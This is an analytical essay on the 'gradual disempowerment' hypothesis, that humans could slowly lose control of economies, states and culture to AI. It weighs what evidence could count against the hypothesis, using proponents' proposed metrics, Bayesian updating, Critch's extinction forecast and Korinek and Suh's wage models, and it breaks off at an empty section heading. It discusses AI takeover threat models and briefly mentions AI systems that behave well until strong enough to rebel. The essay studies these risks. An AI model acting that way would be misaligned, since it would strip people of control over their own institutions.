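# What Would Count as Evidence Against Gradual Disempowerment by AI

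## What the hypothesis claims and what counts as evidence against it

Gradual disempowerment is a proposed way that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures without a sudden seizure of power by AI. AI systems would take over work and decisions piece by piece, because they did them better or more cheaply, until human wishes had little effect on what happened. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and a conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed in July. Most earlier work on AI catastrophe concerned deliberate misuse, or a system with goals its makers did not intend that abruptly tries to take control. Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to seek power, because the loss would result from the combined choices of firms,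 officials and ordinary users following their own incentives.

### The six claims

In plain words, the argument runs like this:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems mostly produce what people want, though imperfectly, and nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human work and thought in order to run.
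3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the next. Money buys political influence, for instance, and political influence makes more money.
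6. If the drift goes far enough, and especially if it happens in several systems together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. At the extreme they could not keep themselves alive.

People exercise explicit control when they vote, buy, strike, boycott or donate in order to change what a government or a company does. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation, whether or not anyone is trying to steer them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment does more than explicit control to keep institutions serving people. They add that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody has measured how much would go wrong if it disappeared.

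"Gradual Disempowerment" illustrates its economic argument with a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can buy one any morning because farmers, crop scientists, hauliers and baristas work for pay, and because the buyer also earns money from useful work. None of them has to care about the buyer. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and payments for labour about 60%, so most of the money passes from people to people. If AI did the work instead, most households would stop receiving pay, and businesses would lose the commercial reason to grow and ship what those households like.

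Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that ruins its workforce loses tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues trace public schooling and wider political rights partly to this need. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with their co-author David Duvenaud, concluded that democracy might be a brief episode that began with the Industrial Revolution. The closest existing parallel to a government without this need is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil money or similar income and so depends less on its citizens.

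Culture depends on the survival of the people who carry it. A recipe or a craft spreads because the people who practise it do well, while a creed that wrecks the communities holding it tends to vanish with them. Once AI systems can create and pass on ideas by themselves, a harmful creed no longer depends on healthy people to spread it. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some of those models then adopted the same personality after a few lines of prompting. By the paper's own account, the harm was small. People also did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, so the case shows that machines can easily reproduce an idea, but not that the idea can keep spreading without human interest.

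### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The sixth claim covers two different futures. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs or protect their freedoms, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because a government that no longer needs its citizens treats them as a nuisance.

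Kings are a good historical example of relative disempowerment, since many kept their palaces after losing their power. Duvenaud asked in the interview how monarchs who once owned everything became figureheads with little freedom to act. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some respects have better tools and wider distribution for their art than ever before but are marginal in the states around them. In politics, relative disempowerment by AI would mean that elections continued but ministers relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law was.

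Some restatements blur absolute and relative disempowerment. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the population is comfortable but has little say over its government, as it would under relative disempowerment. Rising living standards would be strong evidence against the absolute version but weak evidence against the relative one, since growth can mask a loss of influence.

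### The benign automation account

The rival view is that AI changes work and institutions as earlier technologies did and leaves people able to steer them. Its best-known statement is an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Thompson (2026) writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they see AI as a technology like electricity, the car and the internet, and do not deny that it is important.

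Their case rests on how inventions spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products that companies build on it, and both from the slower process of people adopting those products and rearranging their lives around them. A language model is an invention, a code editor with AI inside it is a product, and there is a big gap between the two. Narayanan therefore expects the large effects to take decades. At every stage, people steer the technology by choosing, rejecting, regulating or redesigning it.

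Radiology is the usual example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously overtake them. He has since withdrawn the prediction. According to Prospect magazine, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. This is one hospital and one specialty, and a headcount does not show who makes the decisions. Still, it shows that heavy use of AI and growing demand for human experts can coexist for most of a decade, which we would not expect if AI simply replaced experts.

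Proponents of gradual disempowerment accept that past technology usually helped people, but argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. AI may come to handle that judgement as well, leaving displaced workers no higher task to move up to. Proponents and critics therefore disagree about whether some important work will continue to need people, and whether people could stay in control if it did not.

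Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on different grounds, arguing that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out feedback that corrects them. His examples of correction are the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811–1812, and the rural labourers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He also thinks a single worldwide slide is unlikely because the European Union, China and the United States already govern AI differently. The objection is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and regulation and give reasons (AI policing, economic competition) for thinking they might fail. But Jedlička has a point, because those reasons fall well short of evidence that correction does fail. He doesn't support the benign account either. He expects serious conflict and grants that there is no assurance that societies would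 correct themselves against AI more intelligent than they are.

### What a decade could test

Evidence for one step of an argument does not necessarily support the other steps. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on this for every route to catastrophe. This matters here because four parts of the hypothesis would produce observable evidence within about ten years, but its claim that disempowerment would be permanent would not.

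The replacement of people is the easiest part of the hypothesis to observe. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) is an economic model of firms that can employ both humans and machines. In the model, firms can reduce their human share gradually, or an industry can split into all-human and all-machine firms, with the human firms disappearing abruptly once machine production becomes cheaper. Steady employment could therefore precede a sudden replacement of workers. Under some conditions the model has full employment even with all-machine firms in business, so replacing some workers need not cause an overall shortage of jobs.

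Weaker feedback from people to institutions matters more, because people could in principle stop working and still govern. The relevant evidence is how closely what people get follows what they want, such as whether a government that raises less of its money from taxes on wages also becomes less responsive to voters. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some measures of influence, including the AI share of GDP. If AI replaced a great deal of human labour and this link did not weaken, that would be strong evidence against claim 3, on which most of the later argument depends.

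Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to work against restraint. They think companies that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that hand control to AI, possibly until they cannot compete at all, and that the same will happen to countries. The whole process depends on this pressure, because without it a firm or a state could decline to hand over control. If firms with strict oversight did as well as those without it over years of heavy AI use, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

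How failure spreads from one system to another is harder to specify. In one version in the paper, AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them out of taxes on AI profits. Incomes recover, but citizens now depend on the state's payments while the state no longer depends on their earnings, so an economic remedy has weakened their influence over government. Kulveit and colleagues do not commit to an order in which the systems fail. *Memetic Capture* (2026) is easier to test because it proposes one, with trouble starting in culture and passing to politics and then to economic regulation. It also claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust, but the passage cites only one work, from 2014, in support.

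As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people's failure to regain some lost influence over ten years would not prove that the loss is permanent. Proving that would require explaining why they had no realistic way to regain it. Evidence against permanence is easier to describe. If governments and firms regularly took decisions back from AI systems after years of dependence, without excessive harm or expense, permanent loss would look somewhat less likely. A defender of the hypothesis could still reply that the later, deeper kind of dependence had not yet arrived.

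### Refuting a claim and weakening it

People who argue about AI catastrophe disagree about whether the claims are testable. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks such disputes down into their sources, traces the difference between the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to this question. Andreessen holds that the arguments contain nothing falsifiable, while Yudkowsky describes a specific scenario that he regards as testable.

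The claim that gradual disempowerment could happen is hard to refute, because refuting it requires showing that the outcome is impossible. No survey or employment figure can show that, and neither can the fact that it hasn't happened yet. But the hypothesis also includes stronger claims about probability. It holds that the risk is substantial and, in the sixth claim, that disempowerment would likely follow if the systems drifted far enough. Evidence can greatly lower these probabilities, though never to zero.

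The tool for this is the likelihood ratio: how probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, then gives

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the hypothesis and the benign account are the only two possibilities, and someone gives the hypothesis a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. An observation that had a 40% chance if the hypothesis is true and an 80% chance if the benign account is true would halve the odds to 1 to 8, lowering the probability of the hypothesis to one in nine, or about 11%. Chances of 4% and 8% would have the same effect, because only their ratio matters. Three such observations would lower the probability to about 3% if they were independent, but three reports drawn from the same employment survey are closer to one observation than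 to three.

If an observation is equally likely under both accounts, the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind. Narayanan and Kapoor make roughly this complaint in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 to some disappointment, and they found it strange that one product should change anyone's view of where AI is heading.

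The six claims yield predictions only when combined with extra premises, known as auxiliary assumptions. For example, the prediction that labour's share of income will have fallen by 2033 assumes that AI is capable enough by then, that firms have adopted it, and that no government has prevented the fall. If the share holds steady, a proponent can give up one of these assumptions and keep the hypothesis. Sometimes that is the right thing to do. Someone who believed in 2016 that machines would replace radiologists could say today that the machines were not yet good enough, and might be correct.

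Anyone who excuses a failed prediction by saying that AI was not yet capable enough makes a claim that can be tested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 50% chance of being capable enough by 2033. If it is, and the hypothesis is true, labour's share of income has a 90% chance of falling; in all other cases the chance is 10%. Suppose the share does not fall. That result had a 50% chance under the hypothesis and a 90% chance under the benign account, so a prior of 20% for the hypothesis drops to about 12%. It would have dropped to about 3% if everyone had been certain that AI would be capable. The excuse preserves most of the hypothesis's probability, but anyone who uses it must lower the chance that AI was capable from 50% to 10%, and can no longer use it if tests show that AI was capable.

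The premise that nobody stepped in is harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still prevent the outcome, so if people keep their influence, that might mean the warning worked rather than that the hypothesis was wrong. But they also say that prevention would be hard and would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new research. If ordinary lawsuits, elections and procurement rules turned out to be enough, that would favour the benign account, in which people correct their technologies by such routine means.

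Believers in the benign account can also explain away either outcome. If little changes in ten years, they can say they expected the effects to take decades, and if change comes quickly, they can say people are still in charge of it. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that opposing worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Either side can guard against this by writing down its extra premises before the result is known, along with the measurement that would show each premise to be false.

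## What proponents have said would confirm or refute them

Proponents of gradual disempowerment have suggested many things to measure, but none appears to have named a result that would count against the hypothesis. A complete commitment would specify a claim, a quantity to measure, the level it should reach, a date, and a result that would show the claim to be wrong. The closest is a forecast by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who did not co-write the 2025 paper, and he offered it as a belief rather than a test.

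### The metrics in the 2025 paper

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence separately in the economy, culture and politics.

- In the economy, they would track labour's share of GDP and also AI's share, as a category distinct from labour and capital. They want to know what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make, how much money those systems spend unsupervised, and how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and industries that run on people.
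- In culture, they would compare how much popular content people create with how much AI creates, and follow how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become. They would also test AI models for the ability to move people emotionally, write persuasively and invent ideologies.
- In politics, they would use the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They would also look at AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and the security forces, and at how well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

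None of these metrics has a threshold or a date. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which labour's share of GDP gradually tends toward zero. They do not say how far it would have to fall, or by when, to confirm their view, or how long it would have to hold steady before they changed their minds. Elsewhere they give timing only in words like "soon" and "eventually". They say decision-makers will soon face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will eventually be replaced by those who don't.

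Most of the metrics measure what AI does rather than how much influence people have. A company could let AI choose all its suppliers and still do exactly what its owners and customers want. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms comes closest to measuring people's influence, because it concerns whether they get what they ask for, but it is also the vaguest metric on the list.

The more concrete metrics have problems too. The existing national accounts don't show AI's share of GDP. When a law firm subscribes to an AI model, its payment becomes wages and profits at the software company, as it would for any other software, and a statistician would have to decide how much of the law firm's own output to attribute to the AI. Legislation could become more complex even as public understanding of it improved, because AI could make statutes longer while also explaining them to citizens who could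 never have followed the old ones.

Kulveit and colleagues wrote this list to help people detect and slow the process, so they had no need to say what a reassuring result would look like. They also admit that they don't know how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement, and they leave open where the tipping points lie. Suppose the officials in a ministry draft twice as many regulations with AI's help. The number of AI-drafted regulations would be the same whether AI had made the officials more powerful or replaced them. It has made them more powerful if they decide what each rule should achieve and check that the draft achieves it, and it has replaced them if they sign whatever arrives.

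This ambiguity makes the metrics better at weakening the hypothesis than at confirming it. Both the hypothesis and the benign automation account predict rising use of AI, so a rise should do little to favor one over the other. But if AI's share of decisions stayed small for years after AI could make those decisions well, that would be evidence against the competitive pressure the hypothesis assumes.

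Later writers have not settled the matter. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the same open questions as research priorities nearly a year and a half after the paper came out, and calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment even within military AI alone. Benjamin Boudreaux, who helped build a formal model of the problem at the research organisation RAND, suggests better measures in Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, such as how often people override an AI recommendation and how much time they have to decide. These at least measure what people do, but he gives no threshold for concern or reassurance.

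### Harms that people may not recognise

Kulveit and colleagues end by warning that AI may cause kinds of harm that people cannot easily imagine or even recognise in advance. This is reasonable as a remark about the details of the future, but it could also become a reason to ignore good news. If prosperity can hide a loss of influence, and nobody would recognise the harm until late, then any prosperous year is consistent with the hypothesis.

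Duvenaud made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He compared people to a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. Each meal looks like evidence that the farmer is on the turkey's side, but a farmer fattening it for slaughter would provide the same meals. He thinks that in many futures where people have lost their influence, they would find it hard to tell that they had lost it until the very end.

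People's present comfort is not evidence that it will last, but they could learn a lot from what happened to others in a similar position. Most of the hypothesis concerns how institutions work, such as whether a government still needs its taxpayers or whether a firm can still take a decision back from a machine. People can investigate those questions while life is still comfortable. If people can't recognise the harm, that mainly makes it difficult to test the sixth claim, about where the process ends.

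There is also a limit on how far anyone can discount good news. By the rules of probability, what someone believes today must equal the average of what they would believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

Suppose someone gives the gradual disempowerment hypothesis a 20% chance of being true, sees a 10% chance of a clear, visible harm within ten years, and would raise their estimate for the hypothesis to 50% if that harm appeared. If ten years pass without it, they have to lower their estimate to about 17%. The drop is small, but a proponent who would treat the harm as confirmation has to treat its absence as some evidence against the hypothesis.

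### Douglas's list of research projects

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, joint first author of the paper with Kulveit, posted *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of work he hoped others would take up. Some of the projects concern indicators. He asks which features of the world matter, how to measure and forecast them, how to combine them into a representative set, and how to allow for things that are important but hard to measure. He also wants indicators that governments can understand, though he notes that governments may themselves have reasons to reduce human influence.

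Douglas calls this the project he most wishes he could do himself, but says he is making no effort to do it. So four months after the paper, one of its two lead authors thought that someone else still needed to choose the indicators. He also asks what the world would have to look like in three years for him and others to feel that things were going well, but he does not answer. An answer would have provided a way to check the hypothesis in 2028.

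He also collects the main counterarguments, which are the closest thing in the proponents' writing to a list of ways they might be wrong. One is that prosperity will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. If people's share of income fell from 60% to 20% while the economy grew fivefold, their total income would rise by two thirds. That would be strong evidence against absolute disempowerment, but the fall in their share would still be relative disempowerment.

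Another counterargument is that people can keep pace with AI systems by copying their strategies, much as an ordinary saver keeps pace with the stock market by buying an index fund. A fairly clear test is whether households that own a broad mix of shares keep their portion of total wealth as AI companies grow. As a historical reason for doubt, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started out rich but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. Douglas himself expects that property rights and similar foundations of society will not, by default, hold up in a way that preserves human influence, but he attaches no date or measurement to this prediction.

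In one respect his post makes the hypothesis harder to test. He complains that some readers took the paper to be mainly about competition becoming more dangerous. In his view, institutions and ideas can seek influence without competitive pressure, and technology can make people self-destructive without giving anyone an advantage. If he is right, finding that firms with strict human oversight do just as well as their rivals would do less to refute the hypothesis than it first appears to. It would still contradict the paper's prediction, and proponents who drop that prediction should be less confident in the rest.

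One commenter on the post wrote that he could not form a model of gradual disempowerment that both made sense to him and matched the paper's claims, though he allowed that he might be missing something. He had written his own post on how to prevent the problem. If a reader who knows the subject that well cannot work out what the hypothesis implies, it is unsurprising that nobody has derived agreed predictions from it.

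### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

Duvenaud was franker than the paper about this difficulty, telling 80,000 Hours that statements such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are "very vague claims" and very hard to measure. Measuring them would require defining what it means for a group of people to want something and working out what the group would have got in other circumstances.

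Duvenaud said that anyone who disagrees with the hypothesis currently has to write a paper or go on a podcast. The Gradual Disempowerment Index was supposed to make disagreement easier to express. He described it as an effort by Kulveit, Deger Turan and others to write concrete questions to which experts and skilled forecasters could assign probabilities. Turan, another co-author of the paper, runs Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Duvenaud added that he was not doing much of the work himself.

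The index does not seem to exist yet in public. 80,000 Hours published the interview in January 2026, though Duvenaud and Wiblin probably recorded it in the summer of 2025, since Duvenaud mentions a White House order against "woke AI" from that July as being a few weeks old. A year later, in July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, and none of them was this one:

- The AI Diffusion Index has 21 questions on how quickly society will take up AI through 2030.
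- The AGI 2030 Readiness Index has eight questions on whether the world would be prepared if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, arrived in 2030.
- The U.S. Democracy Threat Index has 40 questions on whether American democracy will erode.

The first concerns adoption, which can't be used to tell the two accounts apart. The third is more closely related to human influence, but American democracy could weaken for many reasons unrelated to AI.

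Turan has helped to produce dated forecasts on a related subject. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss a Metaculus project on jobs whose forecasts include a possible fall in total US employment by 2035. They present it as a labour-market forecast, and Turan has not said that steady employment would count against the paper he co-wrote. Metaculus also hosts a question on whether AI will cause an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030, but it came from a separate study by the Forecasting Research Institute. An independent website, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators inspired by the hypothesis, but its introduction describes only a growing influence of AI and gives no level that would be reassuring.

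In the interview, Duvenaud considered two possible measures and found problems with both. The first was a sharp fall in sexually transmitted disease, which might mean that people had become isolated and were living in virtual reality, but might also mean that medicine had improved. The second was whether people receive more than 10% of GDP. He objected that AI–human hybrids might one day gain legal status as humans and receive that share.

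His first objection is convincing. The second concerns a distant future, and statistical agencies are unlikely to have trouble identifying who is human in the next ten years. The main problem with the 10% threshold is that it would be reached far too late. Labour's current share is about six times as large, so the economy could change drastically without the share falling close to 10%, and we would learn almost nothing from a share well above that in 2036.

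Duvenaud also put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the loss of almost everything he values, at 70% to 80%. This covers rapid AI takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment, and he thinks the most likely future is one in which gradual disempowerment gets partway before something faster happens. He said the figure would be only 5% or 10% if he counted a world of flourishing machine successors as a good outcome. So most of his estimate reflects a judgement about which futures are bad, and no observation could correct that judgement.

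One of Duvenaud's projects could eventually produce more testable predictions. He and a few others, including Alec Radford, who helped create the GPT models, are training language models only on text from before a cutoff such as 1930. They want to test how well these models predict the newspaper headlines of 1940, improve the method, and then ask a model trained on text up to 2025 to predict the headlines of 2035. Facts from after the cutoff keep getting into the training text, and Duvenaud says the work is at an amateur stage. He had no predictions about human influence to report from it.

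### Critch's forecast

Only one proponent's forecast has both dates and an unmistakable outcome. Critch made it in a 2024 post about why he works on AI in healthcare, which Kulveit and colleagues quote in their survey of related work. He believes there is a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination of them. He places 80% of that probability, or 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

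These numbers are specific enough to update. Leaving aside the other dangers, suppose people are clearly still in control at the end of 2040, and the remaining 10 points all lie after that date. Removing the 40 points should lower Critch's probability from 50% to 10/60, or about 17%. He doesn't say how the 40 points are spread over the decade. If they are spread evenly, people still being in control at the start of 2036 would lower his probability to 26/76, or about 34%.

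That calculation requires being able to tell whether people are still in control, which is the problem that has stalled the index. But Critch expects the handover to involve automating a set of industries that could together sustain an economy without people, presumably including mining, power generation and chip manufacturing. Someone could check whether each of those industries can run, repair itself and expand without human workers. If most of them still could not by 2040, that would be strong evidence against his forecast.

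That result would not necessarily refute gradual disempowerment, for two reasons. First, Critch's forecast concerns what happens after AGI arrives, so a delay in AGI could push back his dates, and Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios in general for assuming that AI progress will continue unhindered. Second, Kulveit and colleagues quote the forecast without adopting its numbers, and people could lose their influence without dying out, so their paper could still be right even if Critch were wrong.

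### The commitments so far

Later texts add little that anyone could check. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that people's economic power will become vestigial "within decades" and that over about thirty years democracy will keep its form and lose its substance. It gives no measure of substance, and because it expects the form to survive, continued elections would not count against it. Sienicki and Sienicki place human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but they call the scale conceptual shorthand and say that using it requires value judgements about which kinds of influence matter. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures people's reliance on AI in real conversations, but connects this to the hypothesis only by arguing what would follow if users who rely on AI outcompeted everyone else. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard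 of may be the hardest to stop*, Jay Chooi, the founder of a company that tracks robotics, puts gradual disempowerment at the top of his list but gives no date.

The table sets out the main commitments. "Empty" means that the proponent has not supplied that part.

| Claim | Measurable quantity | Threshold | Date | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces human labour (Kulveit and colleagues) | Labour's and AI's shares of GDP | Empty | Empty | Empty |
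| AI takes over business decisions (Kulveit and colleagues) | AI's share of major corporate decisions; unsupervised AI spending | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Culture depends less on people (Kulveit and colleagues) | Human and AI shares of popular content; human–AI relationships | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Citizens lose influence over the state (Kulveit and colleagues) | Complexity of laws; AI's role in law, policy and security; effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Empty | Empty | Empty |
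| Firms with strict human oversight fall behind (Kulveit and colleagues) | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Property rights will not preserve human influence by default (Douglas) | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Almost everything of value is lost, by fast or gradual routes: 70–80% (Duvenaud, 80,000 Hours) | Empty | Empty | 2100 | Empty |
| Democracy keeps its form but loses its substance (*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*) | Empty | Empty | About thirty years | Empty |
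| People hand control to AGI and die out: 50% (Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues) | Human survival | Extinction | Handover mostly 2030–2040; extinction 2040–2050 | Empty |

The last column is empty in every row. Critch's forecast implies an entry, since people still being in control in 2040 would count against it, but he doesn't state one. His is also the only row with a threshold, and no other row has both a date and something to measure. Proponents may have given a number elsewhere that nobody has collected, since they often discuss the subject in interviews (Douglas gave one to the research group Forethought in September 2025). But a test that critics had to search podcasts to find would do little to hold proponents to their claims.

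### Whether early research can wait

Proponents could argue that the field is too young for them to specify what would confirm or refute the hypothesis. Duvenaud has called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline", in a comment that also mentions the danger of AI systems that behave well until they are strong enough to rebel. He told 80,000 Hours that he wanted his amateur analysis to provoke historians, economists and sociologists into doing better. Researchers who set a threshold before they had a definition would probably choose a bad threshold, and failing a test based on a bad measure would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

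That is a good defence of the paper as a research agenda, but the paper also contains confident predictions. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, including limits on what AI systems may own and progressive taxes on AI revenue, and concede that these will often sacrifice value. The more a government would have to give up, the more it is entitled to ask what evidence would show that the danger is smaller than proponents believe. Duvenaud seems to agree, since he said nobody should do anything really costly on his word alone.

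The defence also wrongly treats every claim as equally hard to test. Defining people's wishes well enough to measure whether society serves them could take years, but the prediction about human oversight can be tested without that definition. A proponent could choose an industry, describe what strict oversight means there, and predict how large a disadvantage firms that practise it will have five years after capable AI becomes available. The answer might be crude, but Douglas himself thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of his projects in 10 to 20 hours.

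A better reason for holding back is that people may game any measure once it matters. Douglas worries about this, and Duvenaud expects the most important measures to become targets in future political fights. That is a reason to use several indicators and revise them, perhaps every few years. But few people have a motive to manipulate the result yet, so it doesn't explain why nobody has written down a prediction for 2030.

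Proponents have not said how far they expect labour's share of GDP to fall, or by when. If it slips from 60% to 55% by 2036, they will not be able to call that a successful prediction, though the omission doesn't make their hypothesis less likely to be true. Critics will have a similar problem if the share holds steady, because proponents never agreed to whatever test the critics propose.

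## Why harmless automation can look the same, and where the two accounts differ

Proponents of gradual disempowerment have not said which results would count against the hypothesis, so anyone who wants to test it has to work out what it predicts. For the next few years, it mostly predicts the same things as the benign automation account, such as more automation, faster growth and better public services. The two accounts are therefore partly observationally equivalent, meaning that data on the outcomes they both predict cannot be used to distinguish them. They disagree about what happens when people want something other than what AI systems are giving them, which may not occur often while life is improving.

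### Why a loss of influence can look like success

Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to bring real benefits. In the AI-run government they describe, crime and petty corruption fall, tax revenue rises and services become more efficient, while elections and oversight boards carry on. In private life, people get patient tutors, therapists and companions that few could have found or afforded before. Someone who holds the benign account would cite the same improvements as proof that automation was going well.

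Even a fall in protests could fit either account. People might stop protesting because they were content, or because the police used AI to predict protests and stop them in advance. Counting protests wouldn't show which explanation was right, but records of what happened to people who tried to organise them might.

Pay is just as ambiguous when growth is fast. Suppose an economy grows by 8% a year for ten years while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 40%. Total income grows to 1.08¹⁰, or about 2.16, times its old level, so

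labour income after ÷ labour income before = 2.16 × 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.44.

Workers as a group earn about 44% more, or 3.7% more each year, while income from capital more than triples. Labour's share could fall to about 28% before workers earned less in total than at the start. If the economy grew by only 2% a year, the original fall from 60% to 40% would cut labour income by about 19%, a loss that people would notice.

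A falling labour share doesn't show that people have lost influence either. Many workers also own houses, shares and pensions, and if they owned most of the machines, they might lose little by earning less from work. The fall would be worrying if most people owned little, or if they owned a lot but had no say in how companies used what they owned.

Knowledge could also decline while the visible signs are good. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises an economic model in which AI gives each user good information, so users put less effort into learning for themselves. That effort also maintains the knowledge that everyone shares. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off, and shared knowledge can reach a tipping point. This is a theoretical result, not a finding about real users. But it suggests that asking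 people whether they like their AI tools is a poor test, and that checking what they can do without the tools would be a better one.

### Wages that rise before they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes an economy in which ten years of rising wages shouldn't reassure people. Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain line, which moves up over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. Production needs all the tasks, so a shortage in one holds back the rest.

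When a machine takes over a task, output rises because machines are more plentiful than workers. This makes the remaining human work more valuable, which raises wages. But the displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. The first effect is larger early on and the second later, so if the amount of capital stays the same, wages rise to a peak and then fall.

People lose their scarcity value altogether when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

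K ÷ (K + L),

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Beyond that point an extra worker is worth no more to a firm than an extra machine. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, so this happens when machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or about 91%. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, start falling at around 83%, and lose about 85% of their value by 91%. Their formula puts the peak at nearly seven times the starting wage, so the collapse returns wages to where they would have been with no automation at all.

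Korinek and Suh then let capital grow and simulate four versions of the future:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely.
- **Full automation in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. Growth eventually settles at 18% a year.
- **Full automation in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
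- **A burst of automation.** Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some stay out of reach. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

Rising wages in the first few years would be strong evidence against the five-year scenario but weak evidence against the 20-year one, in which wages also rise at first. Falling wages are ambiguous too, since they recover in the fourth scenario. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which describes the same scenarios in plainer language, notes that wages can fall even without full automation, because automation can proceed faster than investment.

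Rising wages could be especially misleading as a sign that the danger has passed, because they may be about to peak. In an extension of the model, a tenth of output goes to something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages then peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity value after 25, even though automation is no faster than in the business-as-usual scenario.

Wages are more informative in combination with other figures. In the two scenarios that end in full automation, output grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual. Rising wages would therefore favour the benign account if the economy were growing by 2% a year, but would be much weaker evidence for it at 15%. Labour's share of income can also give an earlier warning than wages. In the example with ten units of capital, the formula implies that labour's share has already dropped from 100% to about 84% by the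 time wages peak. But heavy investment can hide this signal by making labour scarce again.

Korinek and Suh's model describes wages, but not how wages affect influence. It assumes a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so the household's total income keeps growing after wages collapse. The model has no government or elections. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified version of the wage path in their paper, but it supports their conclusion only if most people own little of the capital or have no control over it.

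Korinek and Suh also consider what happens if a society reserves some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even though machines could do them. If there are enough of these jobs, wages keep rising even when full automation is technically possible. Because judges have authority, reserving their jobs would also preserve some human influence. Such a choice would be good evidence for the benign account, in which people decide how far automation goes.

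### RAND's model of who can decide

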